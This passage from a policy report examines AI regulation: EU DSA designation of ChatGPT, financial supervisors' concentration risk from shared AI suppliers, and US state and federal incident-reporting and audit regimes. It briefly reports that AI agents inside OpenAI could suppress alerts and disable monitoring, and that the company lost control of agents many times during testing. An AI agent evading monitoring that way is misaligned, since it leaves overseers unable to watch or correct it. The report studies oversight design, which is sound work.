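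Vermeulen and Lemoine offer a more promising argument. A designated company must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", which could include the chat function. The Commission's designation of Snapchat is some evidence against this, because it covered the social network but not private messaging. But Snapchat users know whether they are posting publicly or messaging a friend. ChatGPT can start a search on its own during a conversation, so separating the two functions would mean regulating only some of the messages in that conversation.

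The Commission says it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable", which leaves unclear whether the rules cover conversations without a search. OpenAI's first risk assessment will show how the company interprets the law. If the assessment omits those conversations, the Commission should object at once instead of waiting for the first audit.

### Where the two EU assessments overlap

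OpenAI has to assess risks under both the AI Act and the DSA. To limit duplication, a recital of the AI Act presumes that a model built into a designated service meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless it poses significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. The Commission should apply that presumption narrowly, because the two laws cover different harms and businesses also use the model outside ChatGPT.

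The AI Act's Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation, and the DSA covers harm to civic debate, so Company A could use many of the same tests for both. For the AI Act, it would test the model before launch, with and without safeguards, but for the DSA it would also need to study the finished assistant, including its memory and advertising, as people use it.

The gaps are more worrying than the duplication. Harm to minors isn't among the four risks that every signatory of the Code must examine, so if the DSA doesn't cover ordinary chat, a provider might never assess that harm thoroughly under either law. An assessment is even less likely to cover the father's question about paracetamol. He asks it through the pharmacy's assistant, which has far too few users for the DSA's top tier, and a wrong dose has little to do with the Code's four risks.

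### What the designation means for other assistants

The Commission judges a service by what it does, whatever its owner calls it, so Mondaq advises any company with a search-enabled assistant and many EU users to start preparing. If only 40 million of Company A's 60 million EU users search the web through its assistant in a month, counting only those users keeps it below the threshold. Lorente and Gardhouse would count all 60 million, because users don't control when a search happens.

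An assistant built into another large service can be supervised through that service. According to a Commission source cited in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The Commission already supervises Grok through X and opened an investigation into it in January 2026. Similarly, the research group AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's data access rules to study whether the AI summaries in Google Search draw readers away from news sites.

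Regulating assistants as search engines under the DSA gives providers an incentive to turn off web search in the EU, since doing so could take them out of the top tier. Their users would then have older information and fewer sources to check. The EU could remove that incentive by making general-purpose assistants a separate category in the DSA and counting all their users, whether or not an answer involves a search.

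## Supervising dependence on a few providers

The AI Act and the DSA mainly address harm from models in operation. Financial supervisors also have to plan for a model that stops working or makes the same error at many banks at once. They have long dealt with this kind of problem at banks and clearing houses, and in the EU and Britain they now also have powers over critical suppliers. Their published lists of these suppliers include cloud companies that sell AI, but no company whose main business is AI models.

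### Twenty banks and one supplier

Suppose 20 banks each need an AI supplier to screen payments, and each supplier fails on 1% of days. Whether the banks share one supplier or each use a different one, together they lose an average of 73 days of service a year. But if they share a supplier, all 20 lose service at once on an average of 3.65 days a year. If they use separate suppliers that fail independently, three or more banks lose service on the same day only about one day in a thousand.

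If one of 20 banks is down, its customers can use another card and the other banks can keep lending, but nobody can step in if all 20 are down at once. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of banks affected. If one bank's outage costs $1 million a day, 20 simultaneous outages cost $400 million a day.

| Suppliers shared by 20 banks | Bank-days lost per year | All 20 banks down together | Expected damage per year |
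|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73 | Practically never | $87 million |
| 5 | 73 | Practically never | $304 million |
| 2 | 73 | Once in 27 years | $737 million |
| 1 | 73 | 3.65 days a year | $1.46 billion |

The squaring rule is invented, but the ranking stays the same whenever damage grows faster than the number of banks. Adding a second supplier roughly halves the damage. Concentration isn't always a mistake, though, because a shared supplier that failed on only 0.06% of days would do no more damage than 20 ordinary ones, and a large provider may well be that reliable.

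Financial firms already depend on a few providers. The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 196 firms in 2026. The three largest model providers accounted for 54% of reported relationships, and the three largest cloud providers for 79%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In 2024 the figures were 44% and 73%, but The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the respondents and questions have changed since then. Worldwide, 76% of financial firms use OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). These shares total more than 100%, so many firms use more than one provider. Those firms may still depend on a single cloud company, because two model providers can rent the same cloud.

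### Four kinds of joint failure

An outage is the simplest kind of provider failure. If Company A's servers go down, for example, payments stop at the twelve banks that rely on its fraud screening. A second data centre will often solve the problem.

It won't help if the model itself is wrong. Suppose an update makes Company A's model miss a common invoice scam. The servers stay up, but all twelve banks let the same kind of fraudulent payment through until customers complain. A criminal who finds the gap at one bank can exploit it at the other eleven.

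Banks can lose a model that works well for them when an authority forces its withdrawal because it is dangerous in someone else's hands. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, its customers had only hours to react. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, reports that the Bank of England's financial stability committee counts AI providers among the dependencies that firms share, and that even a precautionary shutdown could disrupt many firms at once. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a related worry among members of an advisory group that a kill switch for an AI system might also stop payments. An authority with the power to suspend models should therefore find out in advance which payment systems depend on them.

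Insolvency cuts off service more slowly, but the loss can be permanent. A bankrupt provider can't pay for computing power, and its engineers start to leave. A court might keep the servers running for a while, or a buyer might take over the model, but the banks can't count on either.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using a second provider protects a bank from wrong answers only if the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, against 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, against about 13% at random.

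Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models built on the same design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. This trend is a problem for banks, which will tend to buy the most accurate models.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as for models. Test sets like these also contain a few questions whose answer key is wrong. Two good models would agree on those questions and both be marked wrong, which may explain part of the trend among accurate models.

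Comparing models with people avoids the first problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. (A correlation of 0 would mean their errors were unrelated, and 1 that they rose and fell together exactly.) Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the gap is approximate.

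Suppose two fraud-screening models each miss 1% of frauds. If their misses were independent, the second would catch 99% of the frauds that the first missed. If their misses had a correlation of 0.77, the figure from forecasting, the second would catch only about 23%. Nobody has shown that errors in fraud screening are as strongly correlated as errors in forecasting.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With random rankings, almost everyone would get an interview somewhere. When each employer picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some were presumably poor candidates whom any employer should reject. But if banks screened loans this way, changing banks might not help a borrower whom one model misjudged.

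### What recent outages showed

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The computers had different owners but all ran the same CrowdStrike program. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines took days to recover. A provider that updates its model for every customer at once runs a similar risk. Company A could reduce this risk by updating a few customers first and letting banks postpone an update.

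In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services around the world, including those of some British banks. The fault affected many financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The Bank of England concluded from more recent cloud outages at Microsoft and Google that financial firms shouldn't rely on one provider of critical software, Milliken and Seers (2026) report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

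None of these outages set off a financial crisis, which suggests that finance can cope with losing a supplier for hours or a few days. They are much weaker evidence that it can cope with losing one for weeks, as could happen if the supplier withdrew or became insolvent.

### Designation in the United States and the MetLife case

After the 2008 banking crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. If a nonbank company's distress could threaten US financial stability, FSOC can designate it for supervision by the Federal Reserve, which then sets stricter requirements, for example on capital. FSOC designated four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. Only MetLife challenged its designation in court, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

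MetLife won its case in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). Judge Rosemary Collyer found that the council had abandoned two definitions in its own guidance without explaining why. The guidance had promised an assessment of how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but the council assumed that MetLife was in distress and considered what would follow. It also added up possible losses without properly showing that they would damage the wider economy, and it refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. As Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* explains, the judge reasoned that without knowing the cost, the council couldn't know whether designation would do more harm than good.

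The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, and by October the council had released the other three companies too. GE Capital won its release by selling most of its business. That was arguably a success, since it left a smaller company whose failure would do less damage.

FSOC couldn't designate Company A anyway. Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016) notes that a company must be "predominantly engaged" in financial activities to be designated, which the law sets at 85% of its revenue or assets. A 1962 law does let American bank regulators examine certain services that suppliers perform for banks, and fraud screening might qualify. But that power covers only those services and doesn't make anyone responsible for the provider as a whole.

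The case is still useful to anyone drafting a designation power for AI. A supervisor can estimate how many banks would stop operating if Company A failed, but it can't say much about how likely a young company in a new industry is to fail. The law should therefore state that the consequences of failure are enough to justify designation. It should also state whether the authority has to weigh the costs, because otherwise a court may decide that.

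### The EU and British lists of critical suppliers

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, technology suppliers can be designated critical whatever their main business is. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the three EU financial authorities used those registers to identify critical suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They considered how much a supplier's failure would disrupt finance, how important the dependent firms are, whether those firms use the supplier for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. The 19 companies on the first list, dated 18 November 2025, provide cloud services, data centres, networks and specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

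An overseer can inspect a listed company and recommend changes, but the recommendations aren't binding. If the company withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover each day for up to six months. For Company A, that would be at most about $110,000 a day, or $20 million over six months. As a last resort, national supervisors can tell banks to stop using the company, but this would cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

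In Britain the Treasury designates "critical third parties" on the advice of the financial regulators. It first designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, effective 13 July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Form3 designed its payment service to keep working when one cloud provider fails, but reliance on Form3 is now considered critical too.

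Designated companies must test how they would cope with severe disruption, assess themselves, and report incidents to regulators and customers, as Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026) describes. The regulators can publicly censure a company or restrict the services it provides to financial firms, but they can't fine it.

| | US: FSOC | EU: DORA | UK: critical third parties |
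|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A council of regulators | Three EU financial authorities | The Treasury, on regulators' advice |
| Could it cover Company A? | No, because its business isn't mainly financial | Yes, if enough financial firms depend on it | Yes, if its failure could threaten UK financial stability |
| Main effect | Federal Reserve supervision and stricter requirements | Inspections and recommendations | Binding resilience rules and tests |
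| AI providers covered | None | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as cloud providers | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as cloud providers |

The cloud companies in the last row sell access to AI models, including some made by OpenAI and Anthropic. But British oversight covers only services that are systemically important to finance, so it doesn't automatically include every model sold through a designated cloud company. If a bank buys a model directly from its developer, its supplier is not designated.

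In January 2026 a committee of British MPs asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. After the July announcement it said that specific AI firms might need designation as use grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). HM Treasury (2024) expects each designation to take about six months from the regulators' recommendation, so an AI developer recommended in December 2026 would probably not come under the regime until mid-2027.

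### Stress tests, reserves and wind-down plans

Stress tests assess whether banks would survive shocks such as a deep recession. Supervisors could test banks' dependence on AI in a similar way. They might announce that Company A's model will be unavailable from nine o'clock on a payday, and have all twelve banks show how they would keep payments moving. In a second exercise, supervisors could leave the model running but feed the banks wrong fraud scores, to see how long the banks take to notice.

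The banks need to take the test together, because their backup plans may rely on the same spare capacity. Suppose Company A and two competitors each handle the same amount of traffic, and each competitor could handle 20% more. Together, the two competitors could take on only 40% of Company A's work. Twelve banks might each have a sensible plan to switch to the same competitor, but most of those plans would fail if all the banks had to switch at once. Supervisors could ask providers to agree in advance which customers get spare capacity first, much as power companies prioritize hospitals.

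Exit plans are already a weak point. Lewis Silkin reports that firms rated many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan. These plans often assume months of notice, while the June withdrawal came with only hours. A bank should at least be able to fall back on simple rules and human reviewers for a few days, even if that slows payments.

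Bank-style capital requirements suit AI providers less well. Capital absorbs a bank's losses so that depositors get their money back, whereas Company A's customers mainly need the service to continue. A reserve that pays only for running the model would suit them better. If running it costs $150 million a month, a six-month reserve would be $900 million, nearly a quarter of the company's annual revenue. A reserve covering only the banks' share of the traffic would be easier to justify.

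The money would be useless without a wind-down plan, which large banks also have to write. Company A's plan would name the staff who stay on and the cloud company that keeps the servers running, and would give an administrator the legal right to operate the model. It might also include a sealed copy of the weights, though every extra copy increases the risk of theft. Neither a reserve nor a plan would help if an authority forced the withdrawal of a dangerous model, because the authority wouldn't want an administrator to keep it running.

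### Debts that hurt lenders and failures that hurt users

The Bank of England warns in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November that the financing of AI is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company, which spends the money on the investor's chips. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than double the year before and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

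In its July report, the Bank of England explained that much of the debt runs for more than ten years, although a data centre can become outdated sooner if it can't support the latest chips. The Bank also modelled a 45% fall in US share prices over six quarters, together with a sharp rise in companies' borrowing costs. In that scenario, British output fell by 2.2 percentage points, mostly because finance became more expensive. British banks had already withstood tougher scenarios in earlier tests. The Bank cautioned that the damage could be greater if government bond markets also came under pressure.

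This is a danger to lenders and investors, whether or not banks use AI. Users face a separate danger, even from AI companies with no debt. Company A's AI spending exceeded its revenue by $5 billion over the past three years, so it needed at least that much from elsewhere. If the twelve banks had lent it that amount in equal shares, its collapse would cost each about $420 million. A large bank could absorb that loss, but it would still have no fraud screening the next morning. By contrast, if a data centre owner that had borrowed heavily collapsed, its lenders could lose billions, while customers might notice nothing because a new owner kept the machines running.

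Bank supervisors already have tools for the first danger, such as capital requirements and limits on how much a bank can lend to one borrower. The second calls for fallback plans and backup suppliers. But if investors lose faith in AI, both could happen at once, with a provider that depends on new funding shutting down while banks write off loans to data centres. The big cloud companies are less likely to fail this way, because most of them have low debts and strong credit ratings. The Bank's list of five large AI borrowers nonetheless includes all four companies that the Treasury designated in July, so financial supervisors should examine the borrowing and the dependence together.

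### The case against designating AI providers

Designating Company A could create moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they expect someone else to bear the losses. Investors lent cheaply to the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because they expected the government to cover the companies' debts if necessary. The law didn't guarantee this, but the government rescued both in 2008. Investors might likewise expect a rescue of Company A because it has been designated, and the banks that use it might stop preparing for its failure. The British regime tries to prevent this by leaving banks responsible for their own suppliers, and it offers no rescue money. The government would be tempted to rescue Company A mainly because banks depend on it, which they do with or without a designation. A tested wind-down plan should reduce that temptation.

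Designation could also entrench the largest providers if cautious banks treat it as a seal of approval. Regulators can forbid providers to advertise it as one, as Britain does, but they can't stop customers from seeing it that way. But designated providers also bear compliance costs that their smaller competitors avoid, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. Regulators could help smaller providers by requiring designated ones to make it easy for customers to move their instructions, test data and records elsewhere.

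The strongest objection is that models may be easy to replace. Sending text to another company's model can take only a few lines of new code, and many financial firms already use several models. Company A's customers can leave at the end of the month, whereas MetLife's had long insurance contracts. The survey evidence on hard-to-replace suppliers is mostly about cloud providers, where moving data and software takes far longer. But a bank also has to test the new model on its own cases and rewrite the model's instructions, and it may need internal approval before the model can block customers' payments. Other providers also need enough spare capacity to take on customers who switch. And switching won't protect anyone from the invoice scam if the new model makes the same mistakes.

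These objections support designating particular services, and only those that banks can't replace in time. A supervisor has good reason to designate Company A's fraud screening if the twelve banks can survive only a day without it but need ten days to move to another model, but not if they have shown in a joint test that they can switch the same afternoon. The banks' help desks could go much longer without Company A's ordinary assistant, so that service wouldn't need designation.

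## Checking what companies report: incident reports, audits and licensed verifiers

The twelve banks can test whether they could manage without Company A, but neither they nor a supervisor can test how often its unreleased models misbehave, because the company holds the logs. California's dispute with OpenAI suggests how much more a company can know about such failures than outsiders do. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

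A company may also miss its own failures, so a duty to report does little unless someone checks that the company would notice them. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### What each instrument reveals

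Company A reported that its model, with safeguards, raised novices' success at planning an attack on a water utility by 4 percentage points, below its framework's limit of 10. Suppose one of the company's engineers then finds, before any attack has happened, that novices who split their request into harmless-looking pieces do 12 points better.

| Instrument | What an outsider learns about the 12 points | Main weakness |
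|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Only that the limit is 10 | The company writes it |
| Incident report | Nothing, since no incident has occurred | The company has to notice the incident, and the law has to cover it |
| Whistleblower | The figure, if the engineer speaks up | Employees risk their careers |
| Audit of compliance | Whether the company followed its framework, which may not require that test | A weak framework is easy to follow |
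| Assessment of adequacy | That the framework should have required the test | It relies on the assessor's judgement |
| Government test | The figure, if officials think of splitting the request | It covers only the version they tested |

A compliance auditor could pass Company A in good faith, much as PwC passed Facebook. Assessing adequacy costs more and requires more judgement, but it can reveal flaws in the framework itself.

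Whistleblowers cost little and can reveal things the company would rather hide. SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks. An expert panel advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wants to extend this protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act also protected whistleblowers, but the July bill has no such section. This omission is serious because most other instruments depend on what the company records and hands over.

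### State duties and the incidents they missed

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum compares their deadlines and penalties, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) gives the Illinois start dates. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) is the source for the single New York audit.

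| Law or bill | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | One, when a developer becomes large enough | $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Every year | $3 million for repeat violations | Mostly January 2028 |
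| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Every year, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day | Mostly a year or more after enactment |

California and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of these rules targets ordinary product failures, so even a fatal paracetamol dose at the pharmacy would almost certainly go unreported, unlike under the EU's Code.

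SB 53 also did not cover the Hugging Face breach, because the law generally counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the failure to cover the breach a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act drops the death-or-injury condition, so the breach would probably have counted under it. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

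The public can't tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law. In 2027, the state's emergency office will start publishing yearly summaries that don't identify the companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

California has so far used older law against OpenAI, and press accounts don't mention a claim under SB 53. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta had served an investigative subpoena in September, but his office says OpenAI never answered its detailed questions. The complaint describes the company's response as mostly public information, "self-serving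 blog posts" and redacted messages (quoted in The Vanguard, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations, and is being singled out for a problem that every major lab has found.

If Bonta's account is right, even a subpoena gives a supervisor little information when a company responds slowly. A verifier already working inside the company could have read the logs in July. Newsom's September order asked for advice on such verifiers, including a requirement that companies host one on site, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

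California has taken only small steps in this direction. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws that set up a framework for independent audits and a public register of AI auditors, but companies don't have to use the auditors (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November the governor's panel recommended compulsory independent testing, licences for auditors and a 48-hour deadline for incident reports. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

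A shorter deadline won't help with incidents that outsiders discover before the company does, as happened with the German wiki.

### How the FRONTIER Act's verification would work

The FRONTIER Act would set up two kinds of outside check. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an auditor each year to determine whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would need experience with frontier model safety but not a licence. A very large developer like Company A would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough.

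To get a licence, a verifier would give the Commerce Department a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to find that the verifier is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the plan turned out to be misleading, or if the verifier seriously departed from it, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out. This exception would give verifiers a good reason to record the problems they find in writing.

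Once hired, the verifier could demand unredacted records, interviews with staff and access to the company's systems. Company A could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly designed to protect its secrets, and the verifier would have to describe any significant limit on its access. It would report at least every six months. If its report criticised the framework for missing the split requests, the next month would go like this:

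| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier sends its report to Company A and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| 14 | Company A tells the verifier what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations |
| 21 | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 30 | Company A sends the Under Secretary its response and the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report |

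If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplemental report. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order.

The bill has two weaknesses. First, it would penalise Company A for failing to reply to the verifier but not for rejecting its recommendations, although later regulations might require companies to correct some problems. Second, very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the Under Secretary issues the first suitable licence, but the bill sets no deadline for issuing it. An Under Secretary who opposed the system could postpone it indefinitely by licensing nobody. Congress could prevent this by having government staff do the assessments until a verifier is ready.

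Press accounts say Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act would require evaluators to register but not to hold a licence. Registration would avoid that delay and let more evaluators start work sooner. But the government couldn't turn away a consultancy with weak methods, and a company that wanted an easy assessment could hire it. Licensing seems worth the wait if the law sets a deadline for issuing the first licences.

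### Almost no lawsuits against verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would bar almost all lawsuits against a verifier by people who suffered losses in a catastrophe caused by a model. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a cyberattack cost twelve banks $2 billion but injured nobody, the banks couldn't sue the verifier even if it had deliberately lied in its report. The verifier could still lose its licence, and ordinary criminal law on false statements to the government would presumably apply.

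Verifiers have a reasonable case for some protection from lawsuits. A firm that earns $10 million a year can't pay a billion-dollar claim, and its insurer would probably refuse to cover one. In July 2010 Congress made it easier to sue credit-rating agencies over ratings quoted in offering documents. The agencies then refused to let companies quote their ratings, but the rules required those quotes for many public sales of loan-backed securities. The market stalled, and within days the US securities regulator (the SEC) waived the requirement.

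That episode supports limiting liability, but not protecting a verifier that lies. Congress could cap damages for carelessness at, say, five times the verifier's annual fee and leave damages for deliberate misconduct uncapped, even when the only harm is financial.

### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

Company A would choose and pay its verifier. For compliance audits, the FRONTIER Act forbids fees that depend on the result, and it requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers. But a verifier paid a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract. If the bill's top tier contains about five companies and two verifiers split them, a verifier that loses one client loses a third or half of its business. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, who works at the AI evaluator METR, told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain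 good relationships" with the labs.

The best evidence on this problem comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 factories under new rules for two years. They assigned these factories' auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

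Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

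The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The central fee was also higher than the usual price of an audit, which may have made thorough work affordable. AI is also harder to measure than smoke. A second engineer can repeat a particle reading, and a second verifier could repeat Company A's trial with novices, but there is no comparable way to repeat a judgement that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. TechNet, an industry group, similarly complained that the Illinois audits would force private firms into "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

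Credit ratings involve more judgement, but their history suggests the same conclusion. Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies it rated instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, because Standard & Poor's ratings rose.

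The consequences were much worse with mortgage securities. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up far better, although issuers paid for those too. Mortgage securities were new and complicated, and the rating business for them depended on a few large clients who could go elsewhere. AI verification looks more like the mortgage business than the corporate bond market.

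After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate complex securities. The final 2010 law replaced the board with a study, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies. The law also added yearly government inspections and made it easier to sue the agencies. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015) that, after the law passed, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and more false warnings, and their ratings became less informative. Tougher penalties may have made the agencies more cautious without making them more accurate.

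Lawmakers have adopted the licence more readily than the changes tested in Gujarat:

| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act | California panel's recommendations, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| A licence that the government can revoke | Yes, for verifiers | Yes |
| Someone else chooses the verifier | No | The state should consider it |
| Payment from a central pool | No | No |
| A second team repeats some tests | Only when the Under Secretary asks | Not mentioned |
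| A yearly review of verifiers' independence | Yes, by Congress's audit office | Not mentioned |

Illinois requires developers to hire outside auditors but doesn't license them, so it has none of these safeguards.

A better system would let the authority pick a qualified verifier by lottery for a three-year term, pay it from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat a tenth of its tests without warning. If verification cost Company A $10 million a year and the repeats another $1 million, the total would be less than 0.3% of its revenue. The company could object to a verifier over a conflict of interest or poor security, but not over its past findings. A lottery among two or three firms wouldn't be very random, but it would still stop a company from dismissing a verifier over a harsh report.

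### Spotting a failing audit from the public version

Most readers would see only a redacted report. The section on scope is a good place to start, because an audit can be accurate about what it covers and still miss the main danger. PwC left out some of Facebook's affiliates, and a report on Company A might similarly leave out models that only its staff use. It might also describe interviews and documents but no tests. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to cover internal use and disclose limits on their access, so readers could check the report for both.

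Some redaction is reasonable. Company A shouldn't publish instructions for splitting a dangerous request, but it can publish the number of people in the trial and how often they succeeded. If it blacks out those figures, nobody can judge the conclusion. The bill would require the company to describe and justify each redaction. A reader who finds the justification weak could complain to a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, and the attorney general could then ask the Under Secretary to review the redaction.

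A long run of perfect reports is also suspicious. Suppose a verifier checks 40 safeguards for each report, and even a well-run company fails 3% of these checks. If failures are independent, about 30% of reports would show no failures, but four in a row would be perfect less than 1% of the time. A company with that record may be exceptional, but it's more likely that the verifier chose easy checks or didn't check thoroughly.

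It is harder for outsiders to judge whether Company A acts on the verifier's recommendations. The bill doesn't require the company to publish its reply or the verifier's opinion of it, and the verifier can give a favourable opinion based only on a promise. Readers therefore have to compare successive reports to see whether the same recommendation reappears. Supplemental reports wouldn't have to be public either, so Company A's website could keep showing a favourable report for months after the verifier had told the government that it was no longer valid. Congress should require the company to post a notice as soon as the verifier tells the government this.

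## Protecting the people who use the service

Parents are more likely to see an advertisement for Company A's assistant, pay for a subscription and let their children use it than to read a verifier's report on the company. Consumer law governs that transaction, and it applies to any company in the chain, whatever its size or training compute.

In this hypothetical example, Company A also advertises its assistant as "safe for teens", though it knows from its own tests that the assistant's safeguards weaken in long conversations. Subscribers who want to cancel must click through six screens and then phone an office that opens only on weekday mornings.

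### Deception and unfairness in American law

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans both deceptive and unfair practices, with a separate test for each. Under the FTC (1983) test, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The agency doesn't have to show that anyone was misled.

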